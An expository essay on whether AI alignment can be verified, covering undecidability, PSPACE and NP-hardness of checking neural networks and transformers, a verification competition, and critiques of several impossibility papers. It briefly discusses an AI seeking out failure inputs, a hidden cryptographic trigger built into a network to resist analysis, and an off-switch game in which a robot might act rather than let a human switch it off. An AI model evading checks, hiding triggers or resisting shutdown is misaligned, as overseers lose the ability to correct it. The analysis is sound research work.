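In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the P versus NP question as still open in December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof. He also points out that, even if P ≠ NP, existing methods may work well on the problems people care about. A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out a fast method that works for all programs, but it would not show that any particular AI system is hard to check.

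### Programs with limited memory

Halting is decidable for a machine with a fixed amount of memory. A Turing machine with 10 states and two symbols that uses only 100 squares of tape has at most $10 \times 100 \times 2^{100}$ configurations, or about $10^{33}$. If it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever. An examiner can therefore decide whether it halts by simulating it and counting its steps, and a counter with 110 binary digits is large enough.

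To follow a single run of a computer with one megabit of memory, an examiner needs about one megabit for a copy of that memory and another for a step counter. Melo and colleagues therefore overstate the memory needed when they say that checking a finite computer requires a much larger one. The obstacle is time, since the run could last up to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps before it repeats.

For an AI agent, the relevant memory also includes everything it can write to and read back later. An agent that can save files online or rent more servers has far more memory than the computer it started on. A certifier who relies on a memory limit would have to enforce it across all of this memory.

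We can describe the difficulty more precisely with PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, though the running time may grow much faster. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in the class.

Suppose that we receive a program, an input and a row of $s$ marks, and have to determine whether the program does harm on that input without using more than $s$ squares of tape. This problem is PSPACE-complete for two reasons:

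- An examiner can solve it with limited memory, by simulating the program on $s$ squares and counting the steps as above.
- Any problem in PSPACE can be turned into this one. Let *A* be an algorithm that solves the other problem, and let $x$ be one of its questions. Write a program that runs *A* on $x$ and does harm if the answer is "yes", and supply as many marks as *A* needs squares. Writing this down takes only polynomial time, and the checker's verdict then gives the answer to $x$.

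The problem stays in PSPACE even if we ask about every input up to a stated length instead of just one, because the examiner can erase its work after each input and reuse the memory for the next.

If P ≠ PSPACE, no polynomial-time method can check all memory-limited programs correctly. Nobody has proved that P ≠ PSPACE, though it would follow from P ≠ NP, because every NP problem is also in PSPACE. This limit is therefore less certain than the one for programs that may run for $2^n$ steps, which follows from the time hierarchy theorem alone.

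### Every finite machine at once

Gumbau Mezquita argues that undecidability still applies to finite machines that always halt, based on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The theorem is about sentences of first-order logic, a formal language that describes objects and their relations with terms such as "and", "not", "every" and "some". Some sentences hold in every finite structure but not in every infinite one. For example, any finite list of different numbers has a largest member, but the list of all whole numbers does not. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can confirm every sentence that is true in all finite structures.

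The proof turns the run of a Turing machine $T$ into a table with a row for each moment and a column for each square of tape. One can write a sentence stating that the first row is a blank tape, that each row follows from the one before by the rules of $T$, and that $T$ halts in some row. This sentence is true in some finite structure if and only if $T$ halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure if and only if $T$ never halts. No algorithm can confirm that $T$ never halts for every $T$ that runs forever.

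Confirming that a first-order sentence is true in all finite structures is harder than confirming that it is true in all structures, including infinite ones. If a sentence is true in all structures, it has a formal proof, and a search through all possible proofs will eventually find it. No comparable proof system covers all the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible hardware configuration and concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all of them, although an exhaustive search can decide it for any one. This is correct and consistent with the finite case that Melo and colleagues describe. Their procedure takes one network with one input size and decides whether that network is aligned. Given enough time, it works for every such network, however large.

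The difference between the two questions is clearest in a program that simulates $T$ in whatever memory it has and does harm if $T$ halts before the memory runs out. An examiner can determine whether the program is harmful on a computer with a stated amount of memory. But the program is harmless for every amount of memory if and only if $T$ never halts. Memory size plays the same role here as the length of the input to $B$.

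A certifier would face Trakhtenbrot's theorem when trying to guarantee that software is safe on any computer. Testing it on all computers up to some size would not be enough, because no algorithm can calculate, for every specification, a size by which a violation must appear if one exists. The certifier can avoid the problem by certifying the software only for computers with up to, say, one terabyte of memory, and repeating the check when somebody wants to use a larger one.

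According to Gumbau Mezquita, a certificate for an advanced AI must cover all finite configurations because the system might modify itself into any of them. But a self-modifying system confined to one computer still cannot use more than that computer's memory.

### How slow must an exact check be?

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that even one finite structure can be too hard to check, because the problem is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE). But PSPACE-hardness, like undecidability, is a property of an infinite family of questions, so we can't infer from it how long it takes to check one specification on one computer.

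The paper also claims that if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications have no "sub-exponential verification procedure". The assumption is too weak to support this conclusion, because it would rule out polynomial-time methods but not those with running times between polynomial and exponential, such as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$. For a question of length 10,000, $n^3$ is $10^{12}$, $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ is about $10^{30}$ and $2^n$ is about $10^{3{,}010}$.

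Some PSPACE-complete problems can be solved in sub-exponential time. One example is the problem of checking a program limited to $s$ squares of memory, when each input must include $s^2$ marks instead of $s$. This version is still PSPACE-complete because the extra marks make the input only polynomially longer. Simulating the program takes time roughly exponential in $s$, but $s$ is now at most the square root of the input's length. So proving that a problem is PSPACE-complete is not enough to prove that it requires exponential time.

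Researchers have relied on stronger assumptions to rule out sub-exponential methods. The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether $n$ variables can each be set to "true" or "false" so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps, and the hypothesis held that the exponent must grow in proportion to $n$ for any method.

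In October 2026 two papers, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's AI model Claude, refuted the hypothesis. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a running time of

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

and notes that both papers describe their algorithms as not meant to be run. The problem 3-SAT is in NP, and the refutation does not provide a sub-exponential method for every problem in PSPACE. It does show that it is risky to assume that a hard problem must take exponential time.

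The new algorithms are unlikely to help search for harmful prompts. An examiner would first have to translate the model's computation into a 3-SAT problem. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) explains that a computation of $t$ steps can become a circuit with about $t \log t$ parts, and the usual translation gives each part its own variable. A model that performs a trillion operations per answer would therefore need more than a trillion variables. Trying every prompt requires an exponent of only 15,610, and the new algorithms do not reduce an exponent of a trillion nearly that far. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for certain network problems, where the translation adds enough variables to cancel the gain.

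Gumbau Mezquita's broader conclusion is that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all specifications on finite machines. This does follow if P ≠ PSPACE, but it does not apply to a verifier that may answer "don't know". Such a verifier can be sound and fast, and its value depends on how many systems it can approve that people actually want to use.

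## How hard is it to verify neural networks and language-model agents?

The time hierarchy theorem and the P versus NP question concern programs in general. A neural network has a simpler structure than most programs, which a verifier can exploit. How much this helps depends on the type of network, the inputs it can receive and the precision of its arithmetic.

### A network with three neurons

In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through the neurons in one direction. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the results and a constant to get a total $z$, and applies a simple function to $z$. A common choice is ReLU, which returns $\max(0, z)$. A ReLU neuron is therefore either "on", returning $z$ unchanged, or "off", returning 0.

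Consider a network that receives one number $x$ between −1 and 1 and has three neurons:

$$a = \max(0, x), \quad b = \max(0, -x), \quad c = \max(0,\ a + b - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

Its output is $y = a + b - 2c$, and the specification says that $y$ must never exceed ½. There are infinitely many values of $x$, so we cannot try them all, as Melo and colleagues proposed for inputs with a fixed number of bits. But once we know which neurons are on, $y$ is a linear function of $x$, which is easy to check. Three neurons have $2^3 = 8$ on-off patterns:

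- *a* on, *b* off, *c* off: $x$ is between 0 and ½, and $y = x$.
- *a* on, *b* off, *c* on: $x$ is between ½ and 1, and $y = 1 - x$.
- *a* off, *b* on, *c* off: $x$ is between −½ and 0, and $y = -x$.
- *a* off, *b* on, *c* on: $x$ is between −1 and −½, and $y = 1 + x$.
- *a* and *b* both on or both off, *c* off (two patterns): only $x = 0$ fits, and $y = 0$.
- *a* and *b* both on or both off, *c* on (two patterns): no input fits.

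In every case $y$ is at most ½, so the network meets its specification.

Each extra neuron doubles the number of patterns, so a network with 300 neurons has about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Many of these patterns may not occur for any input, but the number that do occur can also grow exponentially. If we add a neuron $d = \max(0, y - \tfrac{1}{4})$ and change the output to $y - 2d$, the graph folds over again and its four straight pieces become eight. If we continue in this way, 41 neurons produce $2^{40}$ pieces, or about 1.1 trillion.

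Yet this larger network is easy to verify. Each fold takes a number between 0 and some limit and returns a number between 0 and half that limit, which we can prove by checking two cases. The 39 folds need only 78 cases in total. A network with a huge number of pieces can therefore still have a short proof.

### Why no fast general method is known

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Großmann (2026) recounts in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*. The problem is to decide whether any input within stated ranges leads to an output that breaks a linear condition, such as "$y$ is at most ½". NP-completeness means that this problem is in NP and that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in NP.

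The problem is in NP because an on-off pattern serves as evidence of a violation. Once the pattern is fixed, everything is linear, so standard methods can check in polynomial time whether some input fits the pattern and breaks the condition.

We can show that verifying a neural network is as hard as any problem in NP by turning the problem 3-SAT into a question about a network. Each variable becomes a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means "true" and 0 means "false". "Not $x$" becomes $1 - x$, and "$x$ or $y$ or $z$" becomes $1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x - y - z)$. One more neuron per variable computes $x - \max(0,\ 2x - 1)$, which is 0 only if $x$ is exactly 0 or 1, so the network can detect values in between. Suppose an output counts as harmful if every 3-SAT condition has the value 1 and no variable is strictly between 0 and 1. Then some input produces a harmful output if and only if all the conditions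 can be true together.

Whether a ReLU network satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is decidable, unlike the general question of how an arbitrary program behaves, even though the network has infinitely many possible real-valued inputs. Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, so there are finitely many activation patterns, and checking them one by one always finishes. If P ≠ NP, no method is fast for every ReLU network.

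### What verifiers manage today

Practical verifiers try to avoid checking most of the cases, often by calculating bounds first. In the three-neuron network, *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, so *c* lies between 0 and 1.5 and $y$ between −3 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that $y$ is at most ½, because they are calculated as if *a* and *b* could both be large, which is impossible. A better verifier keeps track of how the neurons' values depend on one another. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem in two, for example according to whether *c* is on, and calculates new bounds for each half. This technique, called branch and bound, splits the problem further only where the bounds remain too loose.

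Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems from 30 collections. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 collections for the previous year.

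α,β-CROWN, which combines fast calculation of bounds with branch and bound, won in 2026. vibecheck came second. Its developers created it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The networks varied greatly in size. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (stored numbers such as weights). The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, but it appeared in only 18 problems. Having more parameters does not always make a network harder to verify. A network that generates pictures may have 68 million parameters but only five inputs that vary, and a verifier can divide a five-dimensional box into small pieces much more easily than a box with thousands of dimensions.

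A typical property is local robustness, which means that a classifier gives a certain photograph the same label even if every pixel changes by up to a small amount. A proof covers infinitely many images, but only ones close to that photograph. Other verification problems involve checking whether a controller keeps a physical system stable.

A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and scored zero for "unknown", so guessing raised its expected score only if it was at least 94% likely to be right. Some correct answers were not backed by a proof. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and searches for the most extreme outputs, and it can report that a property holds if none of those outputs violates it. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

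### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Many verifiers use exact real numbers in their calculations, but a computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds most results. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. A network that added these two numbers would meet the specification "the output is at most 0.3" in exact arithmetic but violate it when run. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of additions, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware.

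This has caused trouble in the competition. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that came within a small tolerance of breaking the property, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran each counterexample through a fixed version of a standard program and required the input to meet its stated limits exactly. If the output only came within $10^{-4}$ of breaking the property, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that software details can still affect the verdict in borderline cases.

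A verifier can instead account for rounding. PyRAT, which came third, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. Another way is to prove a slightly stricter limit than the specification requires, such as an output of at most 0.29 instead of 0.3, and then prove that rounding never adds as much as 0.01.

### Transformers

A feed-forward network has a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, can in principle read any number of tokens. At each position in the text, it uses a mechanism called attention to score the other positions and draw information mainly from those with the highest scores. Without a limit on length, verification has to cover infinitely many possible texts.

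*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) is about transformers that read a text once and either accept or reject it. The question is whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. Many safety questions take this form, such as whether a spam filter lets through any message with a certain link.

Whether there is any text that a given transformer accepts is undecidable in general, even if the transformer's numbers have only about $\log n$ bits for a text of $n$ tokens. A transformer that reads a text once always finishes, so it cannot run an arbitrary Turing machine, but it can check a record of a run. The proof uses tilings, which are arrangements of square tiles whose touching edges have to match. Each row of tiles can represent a Turing machine's tape at one moment. The text describes a tiling, and the transformer accepts it if all the edges match. Deciding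 whether the transformer accepts any text would therefore mean deciding whether a valid tiling exists, which no algorithm can do in general. To compare a tile with its neighbour in another row, the transformer has to find the neighbour's position in the text, and about $\log n$ bits are enough to number all $n$ positions.

Two restrictions make the question decidable:

- **A fixed number of bits.** The transformer can then represent only finitely many positions, so its information about position must eventually repeat. The question is still NEXPTIME-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time.
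- **A limit on length.** If the text has at most $n$ tokens, the question is decidable for any transformer that a computer can run. It is NP-complete if the limit is written as a row of $n$ marks, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written as an ordinary number, because seven digits can stand for a million tokens.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, obtained a more exact result for unique-hard-attention transformers, in which each position draws information from a single other position, the one with the highest score. For texts of any length, deciding whether such a transformer accepts anything is EXPSPACE-complete, where EXPSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory. This holds even if the transformer uses only whole numbers with a fixed number of bits. The proof again has the transformer check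 a record:

1. The text consists of rows, each with $2^n$ squares. In front of each square stands its column number, written with $n$ bits.
2. To check the numbering, the transformer compares each column number with the one before it.
3. To compare a square with the one above it, the transformer looks for the most recent earlier square with the same column number.
4. Each row is the tape of a Turing machine at one moment. A fairly small transformer can therefore check the run of a machine that uses $2^n$ squares of tape.

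That machine might count in binary from a row of $2^n$ zeros to a row of $2^n$ ones. The shortest text the transformer accepts then has at least $2^{2^n}$ tokens. Even for $n = 10$, this is about $10^{308}$ tokens, far more than any computer could store.

The result therefore has little bearing on a model that can read at most a million tokens. Verifying such a model doesn't require checking longer texts, so the version with a length limit is the relevant one. Language models also usually spread their attention over many positions instead of picking one, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether transformers of that kind can be equally compact.

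In practice, they write, verification tools still cannot handle most transformers. The 2026 competition included two transformers that classify images, but these had fewer than 80,000 parameters, while large language models have billions.

### When is a language-model agent a universal machine?

A language model reads the whole text before it adds each token, so the text can serve as memory, like a Turing machine's tape. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) summarises earlier proofs that transformers of a certain kind can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of tokens they may write is at most polynomial in the input's length.

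Some transformers can run any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they write. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) cites several proofs of this, including Li and Wang's 2025 proof for transformers with a constant number of bits. This is consistent with the decidability result for fixed precision, which is about transformers that read a text once and write nothing.

An external memory has the same effect. Suppose a simple program keeps a Turing machine's tape in a file. At each step, it prompts the model with the machine's current state and the symbol on the current square, then carries out the action the model returns. The model only has to reproduce the machine's table, and some universal machines have tables with just a few dozen entries, so someone could test every entry. If the model always replied correctly and the file could keep growing, the agent as a whole would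 be universal.

Tools make it even easier for a language-model agent to run any program. If the agent runs Python code on request, the model only has to pass the code on, because Python can express any computation.

Alfonseca and colleagues' Assumption 2 requires the AI to be able to simulate a universal machine. Strictly speaking, no present agent can, because a universal machine needs unlimited memory, while every real agent has limited storage and usually a limit on tokens or time. Agarwal makes the same point about deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision. A laptop is not universal in this strict sense either. The assumption fits a coding agent about as well as it fits any computer to which someone can keep adding storage.

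Treating an agent's memory as unlimited is appropriate if a certifier must approve the agent for any amount of storage it may later rent, but not if the approval covers only a fixed amount. Even for a universal agent, harm is undecidable only if it can depend on the outcome of a computation, as it does in *HaltHarm*.

The table orders these systems roughly from easiest to hardest to verify. The difficulty listed is that of verifying with a general method that is correct for every system of the type, not that of checking any one system.

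| System | Question | Inputs | Arithmetic | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Does any input break a linear condition? | All numbers within stated ranges | Exact | NP-complete |
| Transformer that reads once | Does it accept any text? | At most $n$ tokens ($n$ given as marks) | Any that a computer can carry out | NP-complete |
| Transformer that reads once | Does it accept any text? | Any length | Fixed number of bits | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
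| Unique-hard-attention transformer | Does it accept any text? | Any length | Exact fractions or fixed number of bits | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Transformer that reads once | Does it accept any text? | Any length | About $\log n$ bits for $n$ tokens | Undecidable |
| Agent that runs any code and obeys every instruction | Will it do a specified harm? | Any length | Any, with unlimited memory | Undecidable |

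### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal uses some of these results to argue that no verifier of AI alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once, where tractable means finishing in polynomial time. Two theorems support this claim.

The "semantic barrier" theorem states that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. It relies on NP-completeness and the assumption that P ≠ NP for ReLU networks, and on Rice's theorem for systems that can run any program. Agarwal applies it to every non-trivial property that depends only on a system's outputs, which is too broad for ReLU networks. For example, "the output for the input 0 is at least ½" is such a property, and running the network once is enough to check it. Agarwal also cites the vast number of linear pieces in a deep network, but the folding network above has a trillion pieces and a short proof. The theorem does hold for properties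 like the one Katz and colleagues studied.

According to the "statistical barrier", a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete, because a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, while alignment concerns every possible input. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, two systems exist that behave the same on that set although only one is aligned.

Each system in the example takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if $x$ is greater than a stored number θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give different outputs only when $x$ is between those two numbers, so a verifier that tries no input in that range cannot tell them apart.

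But a verifier that can read the system's parameters can look up θ and compare it with 0.05 without trying any inputs. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, yet the proof covers only verifiers that learn about the system by asking for outputs. The theorem therefore applies to an outside auditor who can send prompts but cannot see the weights, and for that auditor it holds whether or not P equals NP.

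Agarwal also claims that this barrier would remain even if P = NP, which is wrong for a verifier with access to the weights. If P = NP, some polynomial-time method could check a linear property of any ReLU network over a whole range of inputs, without trying them one by one.

Agarwal calculates that a sound auditor who cannot see the weights may, after $n$ queries, have to reject every aligned system with θ in an interval of length at least $1/(2(n+1))$, which is 0.05 for nine queries. This assumes that the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the worst place for the auditor's queries. An auditor who knows that the boundary is 0.05 can query exactly that point, and will then wrongly reject only the system with θ = 0.05.

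Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to give an output of at least ½ whenever both inputs were between ½ and 1. A verifier that used only simple interval bounds could certify 49% of this region but was inconclusive on 64% of it. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the trilemma, but it is better evidence that interval bounds are loose, since tools that split the problem into cases routinely handle networks many times larger. The experiment also does not establish that the property held everywhere in the region. Agarwal reports 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so the verifier may have been right not to certify all of it.

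### Yao's result on perfect safety

Yao (2025) goes further in *The Alignment Trap* and calls aligning AI by machine learning a logical contradiction. One of Yao's five arguments is a theorem that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the same questions as NP with "yes" and "no" swapped. If running the system takes polynomial time, "Does some input cause harm?" is in NP and "Is every input safe?" is in coNP. A fast method for answering either question would also answer the other.

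The proof turns a logical formula with $m$ variables into a system whose input sets each variable to true or false. The system acts safely if the formula is true for those values and unsafely if it is false. It is therefore perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all $2^m$ combinations of values, and deciding that is coNP-complete.

Yao assumes only that the systems can implement any yes-or-no function on a set of $m$ inputs, but the proof needs $2^m$ inputs and a system not much larger than the formula. ReLU networks meet both requirements because they can compute any formula with neurons like those in the 3-SAT example, so the theorem is true for them.

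According to the paper's abstract, the result also holds "for non-zero error tolerances". The tolerance is the share of inputs on which a system may act unsafely, and the proof requires it to be less than $2^{-m}$. But a system with $2^m$ possible inputs that fails on even one of them has an error rate of at least $2^{-m}$, so a tolerance below that allows no errors.

Yao suggests that society will demand an error rate below one in a billion, and that verifying this is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. The theorem implies nearly the opposite. It applies only to error rates below $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of input bits. One in a billion is below $2^{-m}$ only if $m$ is at most 29, so the theorem does not apply to larger systems at this error rate. A computer could check a 29-bit system by trying all of its roughly 537 million possible inputs.

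A further assumption is that safety requires a guarantee for every input. Yao defends it by arguing that a capable AI with misaligned goals will itself seek out the rare cases that cause failure. This is a good reason to care about the worst input, but coNP-completeness describes how hard verification is for the worst system, and an AI that seeks out such cases does not make a given network harder to analyse. Someone would have to design the network to resist analysis. Yao sketches a way to do this with a hidden trigger that depends on a secret cryptographic key, so that finding the trigger is as hard as breaking the cryptography. Großmann cites both Yao and Agarwal to support the view that general guarantees are unavailable, but accepts that their results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

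### Which of these limits are proved?

Gumbau Mezquita uses "unverifiability" for both undecidability and intractability, reasoning that either one rules out a perfect verifier. The distinction matters because the evidence for one is stronger than the evidence for the other.

Undecidability has been proved both for arbitrary programs and for transformers whose precision grows with the length of the text, so no new algorithm could overturn it.

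The EXPSPACE result also proves intractability without relying on unproved assumptions. Some problems that can be solved with exponential memory cannot be solved in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time method works for all unique-hard-attention transformers. NEXPTIME-hard problems also have no polynomial-time solution. The exact time required remains unproved. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that every method needs doubly exponential time, roughly $2^{2^n}$ steps, but only "under standard complexity-theoretic assumptions".

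The evidence that verification is intractable is weaker for ReLU networks and for transformers with a limited text length. Both verification problems are NP-complete, so they are intractable only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved.

More precise claims about running time often need stronger, less secure assumptions, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed. The undecidability and EXPSPACE results need no such assumption.

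## Can a particular system be proved safe when no general test exists?

Undecidability and NP-completeness are facts about whole families of systems. The most common reply to the 2021 paper is that engineers never have to judge a whole family, because they choose which programs to build and can choose ones they can prove things about.

### The Cambridge reply

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* in February 2021, a month after the original paper came out. CSER argued that a particular system can be proved safe even when no general test exists. Its example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can predict what this program will do, although no algorithm can predict every program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute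 every mathematical statement.

This is correct, and Alfonseca and colleagues would not deny it. They note in their list of terms that some programs are predictable despite the halting problem. Their argument applies to superintelligence only because they assume that such a machine must be able to run any program.

CSER answers that developers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose calculations that serve their goals, and a capable AI would presumably do the same. This second point is weaker, because much of a coding agent's job is running other people's code, and showing that a program will probably finish does not prove that it will.

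CSER also claims that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. But nobody designed Antihydra, a six-state machine whose halting depends on a problem like the Collatz conjecture. It was found in 2024 during the search for the sixth busy beaver. Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, and of some built to contradict their examiner, do suggest that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". However, AI systems are not random programs, so we can infer little about them from the frequencies.

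Designing a particular system so that it can be proved safe is more practical for some kinds of software than others. Programmers write an operating system line by line, and can rewrite any part that is hard to prove correct. The developers of a neural network choose its structure and training data, but the training process sets the weights, and it does not favour weights that make a proof easy. CSER calls the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk.

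In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) accepts that a tic-tac-toe program can be verified from its source code, but argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. The paper concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that could handle that case would also handle easier ones. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single working design would refute it. An undecidability proof does not answer this objection, because it shows that every proposed test fails on some program, not that every program has a fault. Yampolskiy is right, however, that the absence of an impossibility proof is no evidence that a working design exists.

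### Russell's version

The computer scientist Stuart Russell also wants theorems about a chosen kind of machine. In conference slides, Russell (2017) proposed defining a formal problem *F*, assuming that a robot solves it arbitrarily well, and trying to prove that people are better off with that robot. The proof would be about such "F-solvers", not intelligent machines in general. The theory can start with a simplified world and become more realistic step by step.

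Russell writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the machine should pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what they are. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, proved a theorem about one such problem, which Fox cites as a case where certainty about a particular kind of system may be possible. In that problem, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is $U$, which the human knows but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

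If the human allows the action only when $U$ is positive, waiting is worth $\max(U, 0)$. This is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, so on average

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U],\, 0).$$

Suppose the robot gives the action an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 8. A robot that maximises value to the human will therefore leave the off switch working.

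The proof covers every machine that solves this problem, however intelligent, and doesn't require inspecting its code. But it assumes that the human judges the action correctly. If the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to act. Someone must also prove that the program they built solves *F*. For a trained network, that proof runs into the earlier difficulty that nobody chose the weights.

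### Are provable systems too weak?

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", such as those used in train scheduling. They think a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be restricted in this way.

Some restriction is certainly necessary, but it need not fall on what the system can compute. Consider a program that lets an AI model spend money from a budget of 100 units:

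```
spent = 0
repeat forever:
    r = next payment the model requests
    if r >= 0 and spent + r <= 100:
        pay r
        spent = spent + r
```

The model can be any program, and the specification is that the total paid never exceeds 100. The usual way to prove such a claim is to find an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves.

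The proof works with the invariant "`spent` equals the total paid, and is at most 100." The weaker statement "the total paid is at most 100" is also true throughout, but its being true before a payment doesn't guarantee that it is true afterward. If the total paid were 90 and `spent` were 10, the program would still approve a payment of 50, bringing the total to 140.

1. At the start, the program has paid nothing and `spent` is 0, so the invariant holds.
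2. If the program refuses a request, neither number changes, so the invariant still holds.
3. If it accepts a request for *r*, the total paid and `spent` both rise by *r*, so they remain equal. The program has just checked that `spent + r` is at most 100, so the new value is within the limit.
4. Between the last two lines, the program has made the payment but not yet updated `spent`. The total paid is then the old `spent + r`, which is also at most 100.

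The invariant therefore holds after every pass, however long the loop runs. If the model never replies, the program waits and pays nothing more.

The proof does not depend on what the model requests. For example, the model might simulate a Turing machine *T* and request all 100 units if *T* halts. No algorithm can tell, for every *T*, whether such a program will ever pay out all 100 units, but the four steps prove that it will never pay out more than 100.

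The proof assumes that addition works as it does in mathematics. In Java, ordinary whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647 and then wrap round to negative values. If `spent` is 50 and the model requests 2,147,483,647, the sum is negative and the program approves the payment. Someone trying to prove the Java version safe would get stuck at step 3 and discover the fault. Testing `r <= 100 - spent` instead removes it.

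Alfonseca and colleagues are therefore right that a guarantee requires giving something up, but a developer can sometimes get one by limiting what a system may do without restricting its reasoning. Computability theory cannot determine how useful such a system would be. Finding a cure for a disease might take far more than 100 units, and the model could still use its 100 units for something harmful.

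### Verified software

The operating-system kernel seL4 works on the same principle at a larger scale. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's hardware and determines what other programs can access. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4's 8,700 lines of C always behave as a formal specification requires, and so never crash. Later proofs covered the separation between programs running on the kernel.

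seL4 can run any program, as Assumption 2 of the 2021 paper requires of a superintelligence, and the proof still holds. It does not predict the programs that run on the kernel. It establishes what they cannot reach, whatever they compute.

Klein and colleagues spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 11 on the proof, or 20 including the general tools they developed for it. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and uncovered 144 defects in code that people were already using. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly.

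A compiler translates a source program into instructions for a processor, and an error in the compiler can mean that a proof about the source program doesn't hold for the translated one. Xavier Leroy's compiler CompCert comes with a proof that its output behaves as the source program allows. The proof took about three person-years and covers C programs of any length, so verification does not always require a small set of inputs.

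Independent testing supports the proof. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. A few of the bugs were in CompCert, in parts that the proof did not cover. After CompCert's developers fixed these, the researchers tested it for about six years of processor time and never found it translating a program wrongly. It was the only compiler they tested that had no such errors.

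seL4 and CompCert have an advantage that most AI systems lack, which is that mathematicians can state precisely what a kernel or a compiler should do. They refute the claim that only weak or narrow programs can have proofs. They do not show that anyone could write the corresponding specification for a machine that fights epidemics.

### Proving that programs halt

Even for the halting problem, partial methods work well on many real programs. A termination prover tries to prove that a loop ends by finding a quantity that falls on every pass but cannot fall forever. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly replaces $(a, b)$ with $(b,\, a \bmod b)$ until $b$ is 0. From (48, 18) it goes to (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. Because $b$ is a non-negative whole number that shrinks on every pass, the loop must end. Nobody has found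 such a quantity for the Collatz rule.

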